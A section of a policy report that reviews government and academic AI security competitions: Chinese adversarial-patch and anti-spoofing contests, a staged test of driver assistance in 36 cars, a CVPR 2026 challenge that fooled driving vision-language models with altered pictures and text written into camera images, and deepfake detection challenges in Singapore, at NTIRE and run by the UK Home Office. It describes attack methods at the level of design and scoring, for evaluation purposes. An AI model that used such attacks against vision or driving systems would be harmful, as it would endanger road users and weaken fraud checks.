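The main argument for anonymity is that vendors with weak products might otherwise stay away, and the public would then never learn how weak much of the market is. This argument has some merit, since the document results were embarrassing and a company that expected results like entry 4's would have had little reason to enter under its own name. But NIST attracted 45 developers to its 2023 spoof test even though it named all of them, including those with terrible scores. The comparison is not exact, because sending software to NIST takes less effort than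 joining a test with live users. Even with anonymity, the number of systems in the DHS document track fell from 12 to 7.

DHS could keep the aliases and still prevent the most misleading announcements by requiring any vendor that advertises a result to publish all its figures for that track. Several vendors already print a notice that DHS does not endorse their products, and they could easily add a standard table of results beside it. This rule would not help a bank whose supplier doesn't advertise its results. The bank can ask the supplier whether it took part and under which alias, and can run its own test if the supplier refuses to answer.

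## State-backed contests in China: faces and driving

Chinese state bodies have mostly invited outsiders to attack research models or to build software that detects fakes. The US Department of Homeland Security, by contrast, tested commercial remote identity checks against attacks it had prepared itself. In July 2025, a car website and the Chinese state broadcaster ran the best-known Chinese test of products on sale, which put driver assistance in 36 cars through staged hazards but was not a government contest.

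### The 2022 Artificial Intelligence Security Competition

*Artificial Intelligence Security Competition (AISC)* (Dong, Chen and colleagues, 2022) lists four organisations that ran this competition: Zhongguancun Laboratory, a state-backed research centre in Beijing; China's emergency response team for industrial control systems; Tsinghua University's Institute for Artificial Intelligence; and RealAI, an AI security company. Entrants attacked a vision system in two of the three tracks and built deepfake detectors in the third. The table draws on a summary of the report by Dong and colleagues.

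| Track | Task | Pictures | Models | What the leading teams did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face recognition | Fool a face matcher | Labeled Faces in the Wild, a public photo collection | ArcFace, MobileFaceNet and similar | Made adversarial patches |
| Driving | Fool an object detector | Videos from CARLA, a driving simulator | YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN | Made adversarial patches |
| Deepfakes | Spot fakes and work out which method made them | A contest dataset and several academic ones | EfficientNet-B4 and ResNeSt | Trained in stages, partly on unlabelled pictures |

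An adversarial patch is a pattern confined to one part of a picture. An attacker could in principle print it and wear it or stick it on an object, which makes it more realistic than the faint changes across a whole picture that Google's 2017 contest allowed. But a patch added to a stored photo or a simulated video doesn't have to work after being printed and then filmed in changing light. In the bank's app, a printed patch would also have to get past the spoof detector, which might well flag a strange pattern on someone's cheek.

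All the models in the table are published research designs, so the competition seems to have used them in place of commercial face matchers and real cars. The two object detectors date from 2015 and 2018. Anyone can download models like these, so even a team with only black-box access could have practised on close copies, which is harder to do with a vendor's private software.

Entrants in the deepfake track had to identify the method used to make a fake, as well as whether a picture was real or fake. Knowing the method helps an investigator link several fakes to one source. The leading teams used pseudo-labelling, in which a model predicts labels for unlabelled pictures and is then trained on its highest-confidence predictions. This suits a contest with many unlabelled pictures, but it can reinforce the model's mistakes.

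The organisers published the rules and the leading teams' methods in a technical report. Researchers can build on the report, but it gives banks and car buyers no information about any particular product.

The security competition appears to have had no second edition, but its parent, a technology competition named after Beijing's Zhongguancun district, continued. The Beijing government (2024) describes the artificial intelligence section of the parent competition's seventh edition as a contest among 23 companies and teams for ten places. The eighth edition included an industrial internet event in January 2025, according to the Beijing government's *8th Zhongguancun International Advanced Technology Competition for Industrial Internet Successfully Concluded* (2025). Both events look more like showcases for new firms than security tests.

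Other hosts have taken up parts of the work. A 2024 competition in Shanghai drew over 7,000 teams across two tracks, one on deepfake detection and the other on finance, according to the Shanghai government's *Intl teams crowned in 2024 Inclusion's first AI innovation competition* (2024). The nearest successor to the driving track is probably a 2026 contest on driving models, described below. Three of its organisers list Zhongguancun Laboratory as an affiliation, and Yinpeng Dong of Tsinghua, who led the 2022 report, is also an organiser.

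### How a scoring formula shapes a defence

Tsinghua researchers were also involved in a contest for defences, which used ordinary photographs sorted into 1,000 categories. *Competition on robust deep learning* (Dong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes the rules. A model got credit for a picture only if it labelled the picture correctly against every attack in the host's set, which avoids the misleading averages of 2017. The host measured the share of credited pictures at four limits on how far attackers could change each colour value (0, 2, 4 and 8 steps), and the final score was the mean of the four results.

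In an invented example, one defence labels 80%, 70%, 58% and 32% of the pictures correctly at the four limits, and another labels 72%, 66%, 58% and 44% correctly. Both score 60, but the first is better for a photo library, which is rarely attacked, and the second is better for a security check. Entrants adapted to the scoring formula. Dong, Liu and colleagues found that training against changes of up to 8 steps helped most at that limit but reduced accuracy too much on clean and lightly altered pictures, so they trained against changes of up to 4 steps.

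The rules also banned defences that only hide the information an attacker uses to improve an attack, because the host could not automatically design a new attack for each entry. This kept the comparison fair, but buyers can't assume that a vendor's product follows the same rule.

The contest seems to have been one of ten topics in a larger competition in Huangpu, a district of Guangzhou. Each topic had a prize fund of 1 million yuan, with 600,000 for the winner, according to the *Introduction to the Greater Bay Area (Huangpu) International Algorithm Case Competition*. Across all ten topics, 1,678 teams registered.

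### Face anti-spoofing challenges since 2019

The Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation has run a longer series of challenges in which entrants build spoof detectors. Each has accompanied an international computer vision conference and introduced a new dataset. *Unified Physical-Digital Attack Detection Challenge* (Yuan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) summarises the first five.

| Year | Theme | People in the dataset | Turnout |
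|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Combining colour, depth and infrared pictures | 1,000 | Over 300 entrants |
| 2020 | Differences between ethnic groups | 1,607, from three groups | 340 teams |
| 2021 | Realistic 3D masks | 75, with 225 masks | 195 teams |
| 2023 | Surveillance cameras at a distance | 101, in 40 settings | 180 teams |
| 2024 | Physical and digital attacks together | 1,800 | 136 teams |

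Turnout has fallen with every challenge since 2020, perhaps because the tasks became more specialised or because researchers had more contests to choose from. The number of teams that reach the final is a better measure of serious interest, and it has not fallen steadily. In 2020, 11 teams reached the final for colour pictures and 8 reached it for the version with depth and infrared. There were 37 finalists in 2023 and 13 in 2024.

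The contests' themes follow real weaknesses in face checks. NIST's 2023 spoof test could not show whether depth sensors help or how well detectors work on distant faces. The 2020 challenge addressed racial bias by collecting genuine faces and attacks from three ethnic groups.

Some of the datasets are less varied than their size suggests. The 2021 collection has more than 54,600 videos but only 75 people and 225 masks. If a detector caught all 225 masks, its miss rate on new masks could still be about 1.3% by the rule of three, regardless of the number of videos per mask.

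#### The 2024 challenge

The institute's 2024 challenge combined physical and digital attacks, which testers usually keep separate. The dataset has two kinds of physical attack, printed photos and screen replays, and 12 kinds of digital attack, including deepfakes and adversarial examples. NIST's 2023 test left out injection attacks, in which a fraudster would feed digital fakes like these into an app. The challenge tested whether software recognises such fakes, but not whether someone could inject them into an app.

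The task had three versions. In the first, teams trained and were tested on every kind of attack. In the second, they trained only on digital attacks and were tested only on physical ones, and the third reversed this. Banks face a problem similar to the last two versions when criminals adopt a new method.

The threshold rule was more realistic than NIST's, which in effect gave each detector a new threshold for every type of attack. The institute set the threshold during the development phase, at the point where the two error rates were equal, and kept it for the final test. In the two versions with unfamiliar attacks, each team therefore had to rely on a threshold based on attacks it already knew, as a bank would.

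The ranking was less helpful because it used the average of APCER and BPCER. A detector that accepts 9% of attacks and refuses 1% of customers therefore ties with one that accepts 1% and refuses 9%, although the two suit different buyers.

MTFace, a team from the Chinese delivery company Meituan, won. Yuan and colleagues report that the top three teams did much better than the organisers' baseline. Before training, MTFace added the ripple patterns that appear when a camera films a screen to some pictures, and blended others to imitate digital fakes. The "unseen" attacks were partly predictable, because the team knew which broad kind of attack was missing from its training data and could imitate it. Developers in NIST's test had less information, because NIST didn't tell them what its nine types of attack were.

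Security was weaker than in NIST's tests, because teams downloaded the unlabelled test pictures and submitted predictions. The organisers removed clues from the file names, rechecked the finalists' results and required prizewinners to publish their code. It is less clear how strictly they enforced the training rules. Models were supposed to learn only from the training set, but Yuan and colleagues describe the runner-up's method as also using the validation data. The organisers had released the labels for that data to help teams refine their models, so the runner-up may have read the rule differently.

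Companies have taken part throughout the series and made up most of the finalists in 2019. But they entered models trained on the institute's data for the event, so a good result doesn't certify the face check in Meituan's or any other company's app.

### Thirty-six cars and fifteen hazards

Dongchedi, a car platform owned by TikTok's parent ByteDance, published its driver assistance tests in July 2025. Profit's *Tesla beats Chinese rivals in assisted driving test* (2025) and ChinaEVHome's *Dongchedi’s ADAS Test Sparks Heated Debate* (2025) report that Dongchedi worked with the state broadcaster CCTV. The tests were journalism, though CCTV's involvement gives them some official weight. Dongchedi called them an educational programme to help the public understand driver assistance, according to iChongqing, a Chinese regional news site.

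The test used 36 mainstream car models from more than 20 brands, all on sale in China, according to Bridging News. For the highway part, Dongchedi closed a section of real road and staged six hazards with mannequins, dummy vehicles and surrounding traffic, at about 120 km/h. The urban part had nine hazards and added pedestrians and two-wheelers. Electrek's *Tesla tops 2nd Chinese self-driving test, with deadly results from some brands* covered the urban part as a separate test.

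| | Highway | Urban |
|---|---|---|
| Hazards | 6 | 9 |
| Cars | 36 | 26 |
| Runs counted | 183 | 233 |
| Passes | 44 (24%) | 103 (44%) |
| Tesla Model X | 5 of 6 | 8 of 9 |
| Tesla Model 3 | 5 of 6 | 5 of 9 |

No car passed every test. In the highway test with the highest published failure rate, a vehicle ahead changed lanes at the last moment and revealed a stationary dummy car. According to Supercar Blondie's *Massive safety test of Chinese vehicles examined 36 cars*, 86% of the cars failed, which is consistent with the five models it lists as passing. About 47% avoided a truck at roadworks at night, and 58% of the cars in the urban test stopped for a child who ran into the road.

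#### The number 216

The headline of Electrek's *Chinese real-world self-driving test* (2025) reports 216 crashes, which can't be right if 44 runs ended in a pass. Visor's *Just how good are driver-assistance systems really?* gives 216 as the number of staged runs, which is 36 cars multiplied by six hazards. ChinaEVHome counts only 183 runs, so some cars apparently missed some hazards, although iChongqing reports that each model faced all six. Cars failed 139 of the 183 runs, but a run could count as a failure without a collision.

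The discrepancy in the overall pass rate is smaller. Adding the two parts gives 147 passes in 416 runs, or 35.3%, while iChongqing reports an average of 35.74%. Dongchedi may have averaged the rates for the separate hazards.

#### What one attempt can show

ChinaEVHome reports that the results caused wide controversy in China. One fair objection is that each car attempted each hazard only once. A car travelling at 120 km/h covers 3.3 metres in a tenth of a second, so a car faced a harder test if the vehicle ahead swerved slightly later than it did for the others.

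But chance alone probably doesn't explain the whole spread. If every car had the same 24% chance of passing each highway hazard, about 7 of the 36 would fail all six, or about 9 if each car faced only five. In fact, 15 failed every one. There would also be only about a 13% chance of at least one car passing five of six, and two did. Some cars were clearly better than others, but one attempt per hazard isn't enough to tell whether a car that passed three was better than one that passed two. The two Teslas differed by three passes in the urban test, which could easily be luck.

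A maker could also point out that these systems only assist the driver, who must watch the road and be ready to take over. A failed run therefore doesn't mean an attentive driver would have crashed. But many drivers trust the software more than they should, and a test without intervention shows them what would happen if they looked away. The results would support a claim that drivers must supervise these cars, but not an estimate of how often the cars crash.

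The test also measured whole cars, not their vision systems alone. A car may fail because its camera software missed the obstacle, because it braked too late after detecting the obstacle, or because it swerved into the next lane. Dongchedi could publish the outcome, but a regulator with recall powers would be better placed to demand the data that explain it. Nobody tried to deceive the cameras either, so a car that passed might still be vulnerable to an attacker.

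### Driving contests without a production car

Contests with real attackers have mostly not taken place on roads. More than 100 teams took part in the driving security contest at DEF CON 29, a hacker conference in 2021, according to *SoK*, a survey of attacks on driving software (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2022). The contest consisted of separate puzzles, and the organisers checked answers by running them with driving software, mainly in a simulator, though some puzzles could use a real vehicle. Later plans for the event included detecting false sensor data and investigating incidents, skills that a carmaker's security staff need as much as the ability to attack.

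The 2026 contest at CVPR, a computer vision conference, targeted vision-language models, which take in pictures and answer questions about them in words. It did not use a simulator. *Technical Report on the CVPR 2026@AdvML Workshop Challenge* (Zhang, Jing and colleagues, 2026) reports that 54 teams entered. They received 200 driving scenes in each of two phases, with six camera pictures per scene and questions such as whether a collision was likely. To make the models answer wrongly, teams could alter the pictures and add text after each question.

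In the first phase, teams attacked a known research model, DriveLM-Agent. The second phase had new scenes, and the host also ran each entry on a model whose identity it kept secret, Dolphins. The final score was the average for the two models. For each question it worked like this:

score = (100 − correctness of the answer) × similarity of the pictures × 0.99ⁿ

Another language model graded correctness from 0 to 100, similarity ran from 0 to 1, and *n* was the number of added characters. An attack that reduced correctness to 20 and kept similarity at 0.95 scored 76 with no added text, 69 with 10 characters and 46 with 50. Several leading teams therefore left the questions unchanged and focused on altering the pictures. They found that writing placed in a camera picture could mislead the models, which matters because real streets are full of signs and advertisements.

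Performance against the known model did not predict the final ranking well. The first-phase leader, with 56.81, finished fifth overall, while the team in 18th place rose to second. The winner, which had been fifth, scored 76.63. Hiding a model favored attacks that work on more than one system, which is what a real attacker without access to a carmaker's software would need. Teams could still tune their attacks to the hidden model if they saw their scores along the way, since two submissions a day for 20 days gave them up to 40 chances to adjust.

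The scores also overstate the damage. A team that left the pictures unchanged would still have earned points for every question the models got wrong. If correctness on the original pictures averaged 60, for example, that team would have scored 40. The rise from 56.81 to 76.63 may partly reflect harder scenes or a weaker second model, and Zhang and colleagues warn that the leaderboard can't separate these causes. Subtracting the score for unaltered pictures would have made the results easier to interpret.

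A wrong answer about a pedestrian is worrying if a car acts on it, but neither model drove a vehicle in the contest. The test setup had no brakes, steering or second sensor.

### From a fooled detector to a crash

Shen and colleagues divide the problem into two gaps. An attacker has to turn a change in a digital picture into something that works on a street, and the resulting error has to make the car do something dangerous. A contest can be unrealistic in how it treats either gap.

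GARD, a programme on deceiving and defending AI systems run by the US military's research agency, DARPA, tested adversarial patches in the CARLA simulator by adding them to pictures digitally, according to *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024). The paper instead placed patches inside the simulated street, where weather and nearby objects changed how they looked. This test is harder and more realistic, but it still leaves out real ink, dirt, camera faults and the sun shining into a lens. The target was a research model, a version of Faster R-CNN trained to find only vehicles and pedestrians.

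A stop sign illustrates the second gap. Suppose an attack hides the sign until the car is 25 metres away. At 40 km/h, firm braking stops the car in about 10 metres, so the attack only delays the stop. At 80 km/h, the car needs about 41 metres and runs past the sign. A test that counted the pictures in which the detector missed the sign would give the same result for both speeds.

Shen and colleagues ran attacks on stop sign detection in 45 combinations of speed, weather and lighting. The detector's results often contradicted the car's behaviour, which is a strong argument against scoring a driving contest on a detector alone, as the 2022 Chinese competition appears to have done. Simulators are useful because they can run the complete driving software thousands of times without hurting anyone.

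A driving system's other software can also override a fooled vision model. *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) found that attacks that make a car stop without reason often work on several driving systems in the CARLA simulator. To steer a car off course, an attacker must also get past its steering controller and rules based on satellite positioning, which differ between systems. Unneeded stops may therefore be the more practical threat, and a sudden stop on a busy highway is dangerous.

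A simulator can reproduce these interactions only for software that its operator has. Carmakers normally keep their perception software, sensor settings and safety rules private, and may change them overnight with an update. An attack that works on an open driving system in CARLA is a reason to test a production car, but the simulated result does not establish that car's failure rate.

### Why nobody has combined the two

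As of early December 2026, no government appears to have hosted a contest in which outsiders attack the vision system of a production car. The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, does test cars on sale. Its *Trump’s Transportation Department Announces Tesla Model Y Is the First Vehicle* reports that a 2026 Model Y was the first to pass the agency's new pass-or-fail tests of driver assistance. These tests give buyers a common benchmark, but they don't include an adversary who adapts. The best-known attacks on cars in use, such as Tencent's on Teslas in 2019, came from company researchers.

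Safety is an obstacle, although Dongchedi's closed road and dummy targets suggest that a host could manage it. Cost may be a bigger one. Testing ten attacks once in each of Shen and colleagues' 45 conditions would take 450 runs for a single car, more than twice as many as Dongchedi's highway test needed for all 36 cars. A host could greatly reduce the number of runs by using a simulator to find the few worst conditions for each attack and repeating only those on a closed road. The savings would depend on how well the simulator matched the car, so the host would also need some track runs in conditions that the simulator had rated as safe.

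## Deepfake detection challenges in Britain and Singapore

Deepfake detectors are easier to test than cars, because the host needs only a collection of real and fake files. One track of the 2022 Beijing contest worked this way. Singapore's national AI programme has also run a contest for detectors, and the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, has run two challenges since 2024. Choosing the files is hard because buyers most need to detect fakes that criminals haven't made yet.

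### What a detector's score means

A deepfake detector scores each picture, video or sound recording by how likely it is to be fake. As with spoof detection, someone then has to choose a threshold. Contests often avoid this choice by reporting the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which some later TrojAI rounds highlighted. Here the AUC is the chance that a random fake scores higher than a random genuine item. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect detector gets 1.

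Detectors learn whatever separates the fakes in their training data from the real pictures. This might be a seam where one program blends a new face into a head, or a faint pattern that another program leaves when it enlarges an image. A newer program may leave neither. *Assessment Framework for Deepfake Detection in Real-world Situations* (Lu and Ebrahimi, 2023) cites studies in which detectors performed significantly worse on fakes made by unfamiliar methods. A detector could therefore have an AUC of 0.99 on older fakes and still do badly on those made by newer programs.

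Even a familiar fake can become hard to detect once people share it. Social networks and messaging apps shrink and compress files, which can remove the faint traces a detector relies on. A fraudster can also degrade the file on purpose.

### Singapore's contest and the trouble with rankings

AI Singapore, the national AI programme, ran the Trusted Media Challenge to explore how AI could help combat fake media, offering prizes of up to $500,000. It followed a $1 million contest that Meta launched in 2019. Both contests predate today's video generators, so their scores are of little use for judging current detectors.

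Both hosts tried to imitate real conditions by applying common video processing to part of the test data. Lu and Ebrahimi argue that this did little to separate the entries, and they call the rankings unreliable. They cite scores from Meta's contest, which used the same kind of loss as the early TrojAI leaderboards, where lower is better. The winner scored 0.4279, the runner-up 0.4284 and the fifth-placed team 0.4371. In effect, the winner typically gave the correct answer a probability of 65.2%, compared with 64.6% for the fifth-placed team.

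The winner's lead is so small that it could have come from a single video. If the test had 4,000 videos (an invented number), the winner could have gained its whole lead on one of them by giving the correct answer a probability of 80% when the runner-up gave it 10%.

This is a good reason to ignore small differences among the leaders, but the first entry may still have been better than the hundredth. Lu and Ebrahimi did not rerun the Singapore entries either, so their criticism of that contest is based on its design.

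Their own experiments are stronger evidence. They tested published detectors on separate copies of the test set, one for each kind and strength of alteration. The table gives some of the AUCs for still pictures.

| Change to the pictures | XceptionNet, trained on uncompressed data | XceptionNet, trained on three quality levels | Capsule-Forensics, trained on uncompressed data |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.996 | 0.990 | 0.992 |
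| Light JPEG compression | 0.768 | 0.990 | 0.979 |
| Moderate JPEG compression | 0.560 | 0.948 | 0.765 |
| Slight blur | 0.688 | 0.964 | 0.672 |
| Slight noise | 0.501 | 0.590 | 0.618 |

On clean pictures, the three detectors perform almost identically. With light compression, the first detector is already much worse than the others, and with slight noise it does no better than chance. Training on compressed data largely solved the compression problem but helped much less with noise.

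Rankings could also reverse completely depending on the training data. On altered videos, a third detector, SBIs, averaged 0.81 when all three were trained on high-quality data, ahead of Capsule-Forensics at 0.67 and XceptionNet at 0.62. When they were trained on compressed data, XceptionNet came first with 0.85 and SBIs last with 0.81. These detectors are old, so the figures don't describe current products, but a buyer could easily face the same problem with newer ones.

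### A contest built around damaged pictures

Researchers at the University of Würzburg designed a 2026 contest to test this weakness as part of NTIRE, a workshop on image processing. No government hosted it. *Robust Deepfake Detection, NTIRE 2026 Challenge* (Hopf, Timofte and colleagues, 2026) reports 337 participants and 57 submissions to the final leaderboard. Entrants built research models, and the organisers tested them on celebrity faces that software had swapped or reanimated.

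The organisers showed entrants some common kinds of damage and kept others for the tests.

| Set | Pictures | Methods used to make the fakes | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 1,000 | 1 | Noise, blur, compression, resizing, changes of colour and contrast |
| Validation | 100 | 2 | The same, plus two more kinds of noise |
| Public test | 1,000 | 3 | Common kinds, plus black-and-white filters, overlays and another kind of noise |
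| Private test | 1,000 | 4 | As in the public test, plus two more uncommon kinds |

Teams could also train on other public datasets. They received the public test pictures, without labels, only 24 hours before the deadline and could submit once. This made it hard to tune a detector to the test, although a team could still have labelled the pictures by hand. The organisers therefore collected the leading teams' code and ran it on the private set, a form of sequestered data. Those results decided the order of the top seven.

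| Final place | Team | AUC, public test | AUC, private test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ShallowReal | 0.922 | 0.917 |
| 2 | INTSIG | 0.890 | 0.882 |
| 3 | AntInternational | 0.923 | 0.869 |
| 4 | HCMUS-Aqua | 0.878 | 0.852 |
| 5 | acvlab | 0.846 | 0.801 |
| 6 | Reagvis Lab | 0.843 | 0.793 |
| 7 | Hit Virlab | 0.842 | 0.762 |

AntInternational led the public test by less than 0.002, a meaningless margin because chance alone could easily move a score by 0.01 on a test of only 1,000 pictures. On the private test it fell to third. Hopf and colleagues saw no major shifts in ranking, so they did not suspect anyone of tuning to the public test. They are probably right, because the private set was also harder. But the seven scores fell by between 0.005 and 0.08, so a detector's public score was a poor guide to how well it would handle unfamiliar fakes and damage.

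The leading teams generally took large vision models pretrained on huge image collections and trained them further on deliberately damaged pictures, and many combined several models. One team used a published detector without further training and came ninth with a score of 0.824. Another trained only a small final layer on the contest's 1,000 pictures and came last of the 14 teams in the report, with 0.600. Entrants with little data of their own might have done better starting with a published detector.

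A detector with an AUC of 0.917 would catch only about 36% of fakes at a false alarm rate of 1%, if the scores of real and fake pictures formed two bell curves of equal width. The true figure could be higher or lower, because the AUC doesn't determine the detection rate at any one threshold. The published table also gives one score per test set for all kinds of damage combined, so a buyer can't see which kinds a detector handles badly. Testing on Lu and Ebrahimi's separate copies would show this.

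A companion contest covered AI-generated images in general. *NTIRE 2026 Challenge on Robust AI-Generated Image Detection in the Wild* (Gushchin, Abud and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 500 registered participants and over 250,000 images. Its organisers conclude that detection has improved substantially but the problem is "not yet solved".

### Britain's 2024 challenge

The British challenge began with the needs of police and government departments. The Home Office ran it with the technology ministry (DSIT), the Alan Turing Institute (Britain's national institute for AI) and the Accelerated Capability Environment (ACE), a Home Office unit that brings in outside technology. Public bodies, companies and universities could register, alone or in mixed teams. According to ACE's *Unmasking deception* (2024), the results were meant to guide government investment in the 2024/25 financial year.

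In March 2024 the hosts held one workshop for policy officials and another for technical specialists. From these they drew up five questions, which Accelerated Capability Environment's *Launching the Deepfake Detection Challenge* (2024) lists:

- How can we tell which parts of a file are fake?
- How can authenticity techniques confirm where a file came from?
- How can outside data help?
- How can tools help people detect deepfakes?
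- How can software use "commonsense reasoning"?

These questions are broader than those in most contests, which suits an agency that doesn't yet know what to buy. But a tool that traces a file's origin and one that helps an officer inspect a video do different jobs, so no single score could have ranked all the entries.

More than 150 people attended a briefing on 1 May. Teams then had eight weeks to develop their ideas on a shared platform with about two million real and synthetic files for training and testing. Teams made 17 submissions, according to an official case study, *Innovating to detect deepfakes and protect the public*. Six teams presented their work on 17 July to more than 200 people, mostly from government, at the Ministry of Sound, a London nightclub.

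Four of the six teams went on to benchmark tests and user trials: Frazer-Nash, Oxford Wave Research, Naimuri and a team from the University of Southampton. Their entries included both existing products and early prototypes. Accelerated Capability Environment's *Innovative solutions unveiled at the Deepfake Detection Challenge Showcase* (2024) names all six teams but gives no error rates.

Frazer-Nash, an engineering consultancy, combined an image classifier with a method that checks a video's content against outside sources. The company was developing both for operational use, according to its *Taking on the Deepfake challenge in security and policing* (2025). Checking the content should be less sensitive to compression than looking for traces in the pixels. It might expose a fake speech by a minister, but would be less useful against a fake video call from someone's grandchild, because there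 may be no outside record to check.

The organisers' main lesson was that curated data is critical, and they said that files closer to real police work would have helped. In a later project with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, ACE moved away from volume and built a reusable "gold standard" dataset to test a detection tool called EVITA. This change was sensible, because two million files are of limited use for testing if few of them resemble what an investigator finds on a suspect's phone.

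### The January 2026 event

According to techUK's *UK Home Office Deepfake Detection Challenge 2026*, the second challenge was open to anyone with a deepfake detection tool, and the Home Office contacted those it selected. Biometric Update's *UK tackles threat of generative AI with new Deepfake Detection Challenge* describes two stages, a benchmark test followed by a live event. The public announcements don't explain how the hosts scored the benchmark.

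The live event took place over four days in late January at Microsoft's London offices. Teams sorted real, fake and partly manipulated recordings and images under time pressure. The five scenarios covered victim identification, election security, organised crime, impersonation and fraudulent documents. Each had its own dataset, which the organisers released at different times, according to ACE.

The government counted more than 350 participants, including Interpol and members of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. ACE counted more than 450, according to Biometric Update's *New UK deepfake detection testing framework, challenge aim to meet crisis head-on*. Only 16 teams competed, and the University of York's had four members, so many of the participants were probably observers or staff.

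A live exercise can test whether people and software work well together under pressure, which an AUC can't measure. York's team, which specialises in forensic speech analysis, worked closely with Southampton's. York's team received commendations for explainability and collaboration, according to the University of York's *York forensic speech science team commended at Deepfake Detection Challenge* (2026). Explainability matters if an expert has to defend a finding in court, but a police force can't use the commendations to judge how often the team was right.

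### The evaluation framework

The Home Office wants a repeatable way to compare detectors, in addition to holding occasional events. In September 2025, a minister told Parliament in a written answer that the challenge had produced a tool for evaluating detection technologies, and that the tool was being considered as a potential global standard (Phillips, 2025, *Artificial Intelligence*).

On 5 February 2026 the British government announced what it called a world-first framework for evaluating deepfake detection. *Government leads global fight against deepfake threats* (2026) says the framework will test leading detectors against threats such as sexual abuse, fraud and impersonation, then help set clear expectations for industry. *Science-led collaboration against deepfakes* (2026), a follow-up published two weeks later, says the Home Office and its partners had "launched" the framework,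 but that the results would set standards only "once complete".

In March the government's fraud strategy still described departments as working to create the framework, according to Biometric Update's *UK fraud strategy considers business digital identity and IDV*. The strategy also committed the Home Office to keep evaluating detection tools. It is unclear whether the framework is now finished.

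The criteria, which Phillips (2026) lists in *Disinformation*, sensibly cover accuracy, false positives, false negatives, resilience to adversarial attacks and usability in high-volume investigations. Volume matters because officers can face up to a million child abuse images on a single seized phone, police told ACE. If 10,000 of those million images were synthetic, a detector that caught 90% of them but wrongly flagged 5% of the real ones would flag 9,000 synthetic images and 49,500 real ones. If officers set aside everything it flagged, they could overlook children who need help, so mistaking a real image for a fake may be the worse error in victim identification.

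### What the public can see

The Home Office has published much more about how it organised this work than about how well the detectors performed.

| | Public | Apparently unpublished |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 challenge | The five questions, the six finalists and the four taken to trials | Scores, test files and trial results |
| January 2026 challenge | The scenario themes, the number of teams and some commendations | Benchmark scores, rankings and test files |
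| Evaluation framework | Its partners and general criteria | The framework itself and results for any detector |

Some entrants have published their own accounts, but as with the US Homeland Security tests, readers depend on what each entrant chooses to disclose. PA Consulting's *Deepfakes* describes the firm's response to the 2024 question about helping people detect fakes. Frazer-Nash writes that its work was shortlisted from "hundreds of ideas", while the official count was 17 submissions. The company may be counting ideas from an earlier stage, but outsiders can't check this.

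When a member of Parliament asked for an evaluation of the framework, Phillips replied that it was "security-sensitive" and that the government would not publish it because publication could help adversaries bypass defensive measures. That is a good reason to withhold the test files and perhaps some details of the attacks, but a weaker reason to withhold every error rate. NIST kept its spoof images and most of its attack types secret but still published each developer's results. The Home Office could do the same, or at least publish ranges of error rates for each kind of media.

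Secrecy also complicates the plan to set expectations for industry. Vendors need to see a standard to build to it, so the government will have to publish some requirements separately or share them with vendors in confidence. Sharing them in confidence would leave other buyers, such as banks and newspapers, without the comparison they need.

### Would better detection help?

Ilia Kolochenko, chief executive of the Swiss cybersecurity company ImmuniWeb, doubts that the framework will bring systemic improvement soon. In The Register's *UK's 'world-first' deepfake detection framework unlikely to stop the fakes, says expert* (2026), Kolochenko points out that open-source tools and expert groups already track AI-generated content, and asks what happens once a fake is detected. Reputable websites will probably remove a harmful fake without scientific proof, and anonymous ones may ignore such proof.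 Kolochenko wants enforceable laws worldwide instead of codes of conduct.

This objection is strongest for fakes that spread online. It is weaker for police who need to find a real victim, or for a bank that can refuse a payment, because they can act on a detector's result without a website's cooperation. False positives are a more serious problem for these users. The News Media Coalition's *Deepfakes at industrial scale*, written after its representatives observed the live event, warns that false positives can wrongly implicate real people, and that even strong detectors can struggle with compressed or re-uploaded files.

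The government accepts part of Kolochenko's argument. When it announced the framework, the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, called detection "only part of the solution" and pointed to new offences for creating intimate images without consent and a planned ban on "nudification" tools. Phillips set the framework the narrower goal of providing comparable figures to help public bodies choose what to buy. It could meet that goal even if the number of deepfakes kept rising.

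Ministers also stress the scale of the problem, but their main figure is less well supported than it appears. The case study on the 2024 challenge projected that eight million deepfakes would be shared in 2025. By 5 February 2026 the same figure was being described as an estimate, and two weeks later the government stated that around eight million "were shared". None of these statements explains how the deepfakes were counted.

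In December 2026, ministers rejected a ban on AI deepfakes of politicians, saying there was no failsafe way to tell when AI had made something (Mortimer, 2026, *Ministers Reject Ban on AI Deepfakes of Politicians*). The NTIRE results support that technical claim. But besides a detector's output, a court could consider where a file came from, who first posted it and whether the politician was somewhere else at the time.

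## How an agency sets up a competition

Before anyone enters a competition, the agency needs legal authority to run it and permission to attack the systems in it. It should also decide in advance what to do with any flaws that entrants find. In the United States, the agency can offer a prize or sign a research agreement with each vendor.

### Prizes and research agreements

The *Prize competitions* section of the U.S. Code lets the head of any federal agency award prizes for innovation that could advance the agency's mission. It covers prizes for solving a well-defined problem and lets agencies devise other types, so a contest to break a face-matching system fits fairly easily.

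Before announcing a prize, the agency must have the money or a written commitment for it. It then publishes a notice on a public government website. The notice explains who may enter, how to register, what the prize is and how judges will choose the winner. Judges can come from outside government but can't have financial or family ties to an entrant. Companies may help to pay, but the agency can't favour a donor. The agency's head must approve awards of more than $1 million, and the agency must give Congress 30 days' notice before offering more than $50 million.

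Only US citizens, permanent residents and organisations incorporated and based in the United States can win cash. CyberLink, Kakao Brain and STCON, which supplied three of the four algorithms that NIST combined in 2023, would have been ineligible for cash unless they entered through American subsidiaries. Foreign teams could still compete for publicity or a non-cash award if the agency's rules allowed it.

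The government gains no interest in entrants' intellectual property without their written consent, though it may negotiate a licence. In an attack contest the valuable invention is the attack, so an agency that wants to reuse the attacks in later tests should get consent before the event. Entrants must waive most claims against the government, but the agency can't make them waive claims over misuse of their trade secrets.

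Prizes suit attackers better than vendors, who mainly want a result they can advertise and some assurance about how the agency will treat their software. To test vendors' products, an agency can use a cooperative research and development agreement, which a separate federal statute allows. The agency contributes staff, laboratories and equipment but no money, while the company contributes its product and sometimes funds. The agency can agree to keep commercially sensitive results confidential for up to five years. This helps recruit vendors but could keep the results from the public, so the two sides should agree before signing on what the agency will publish.

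### Lessons from 814 federal competitions

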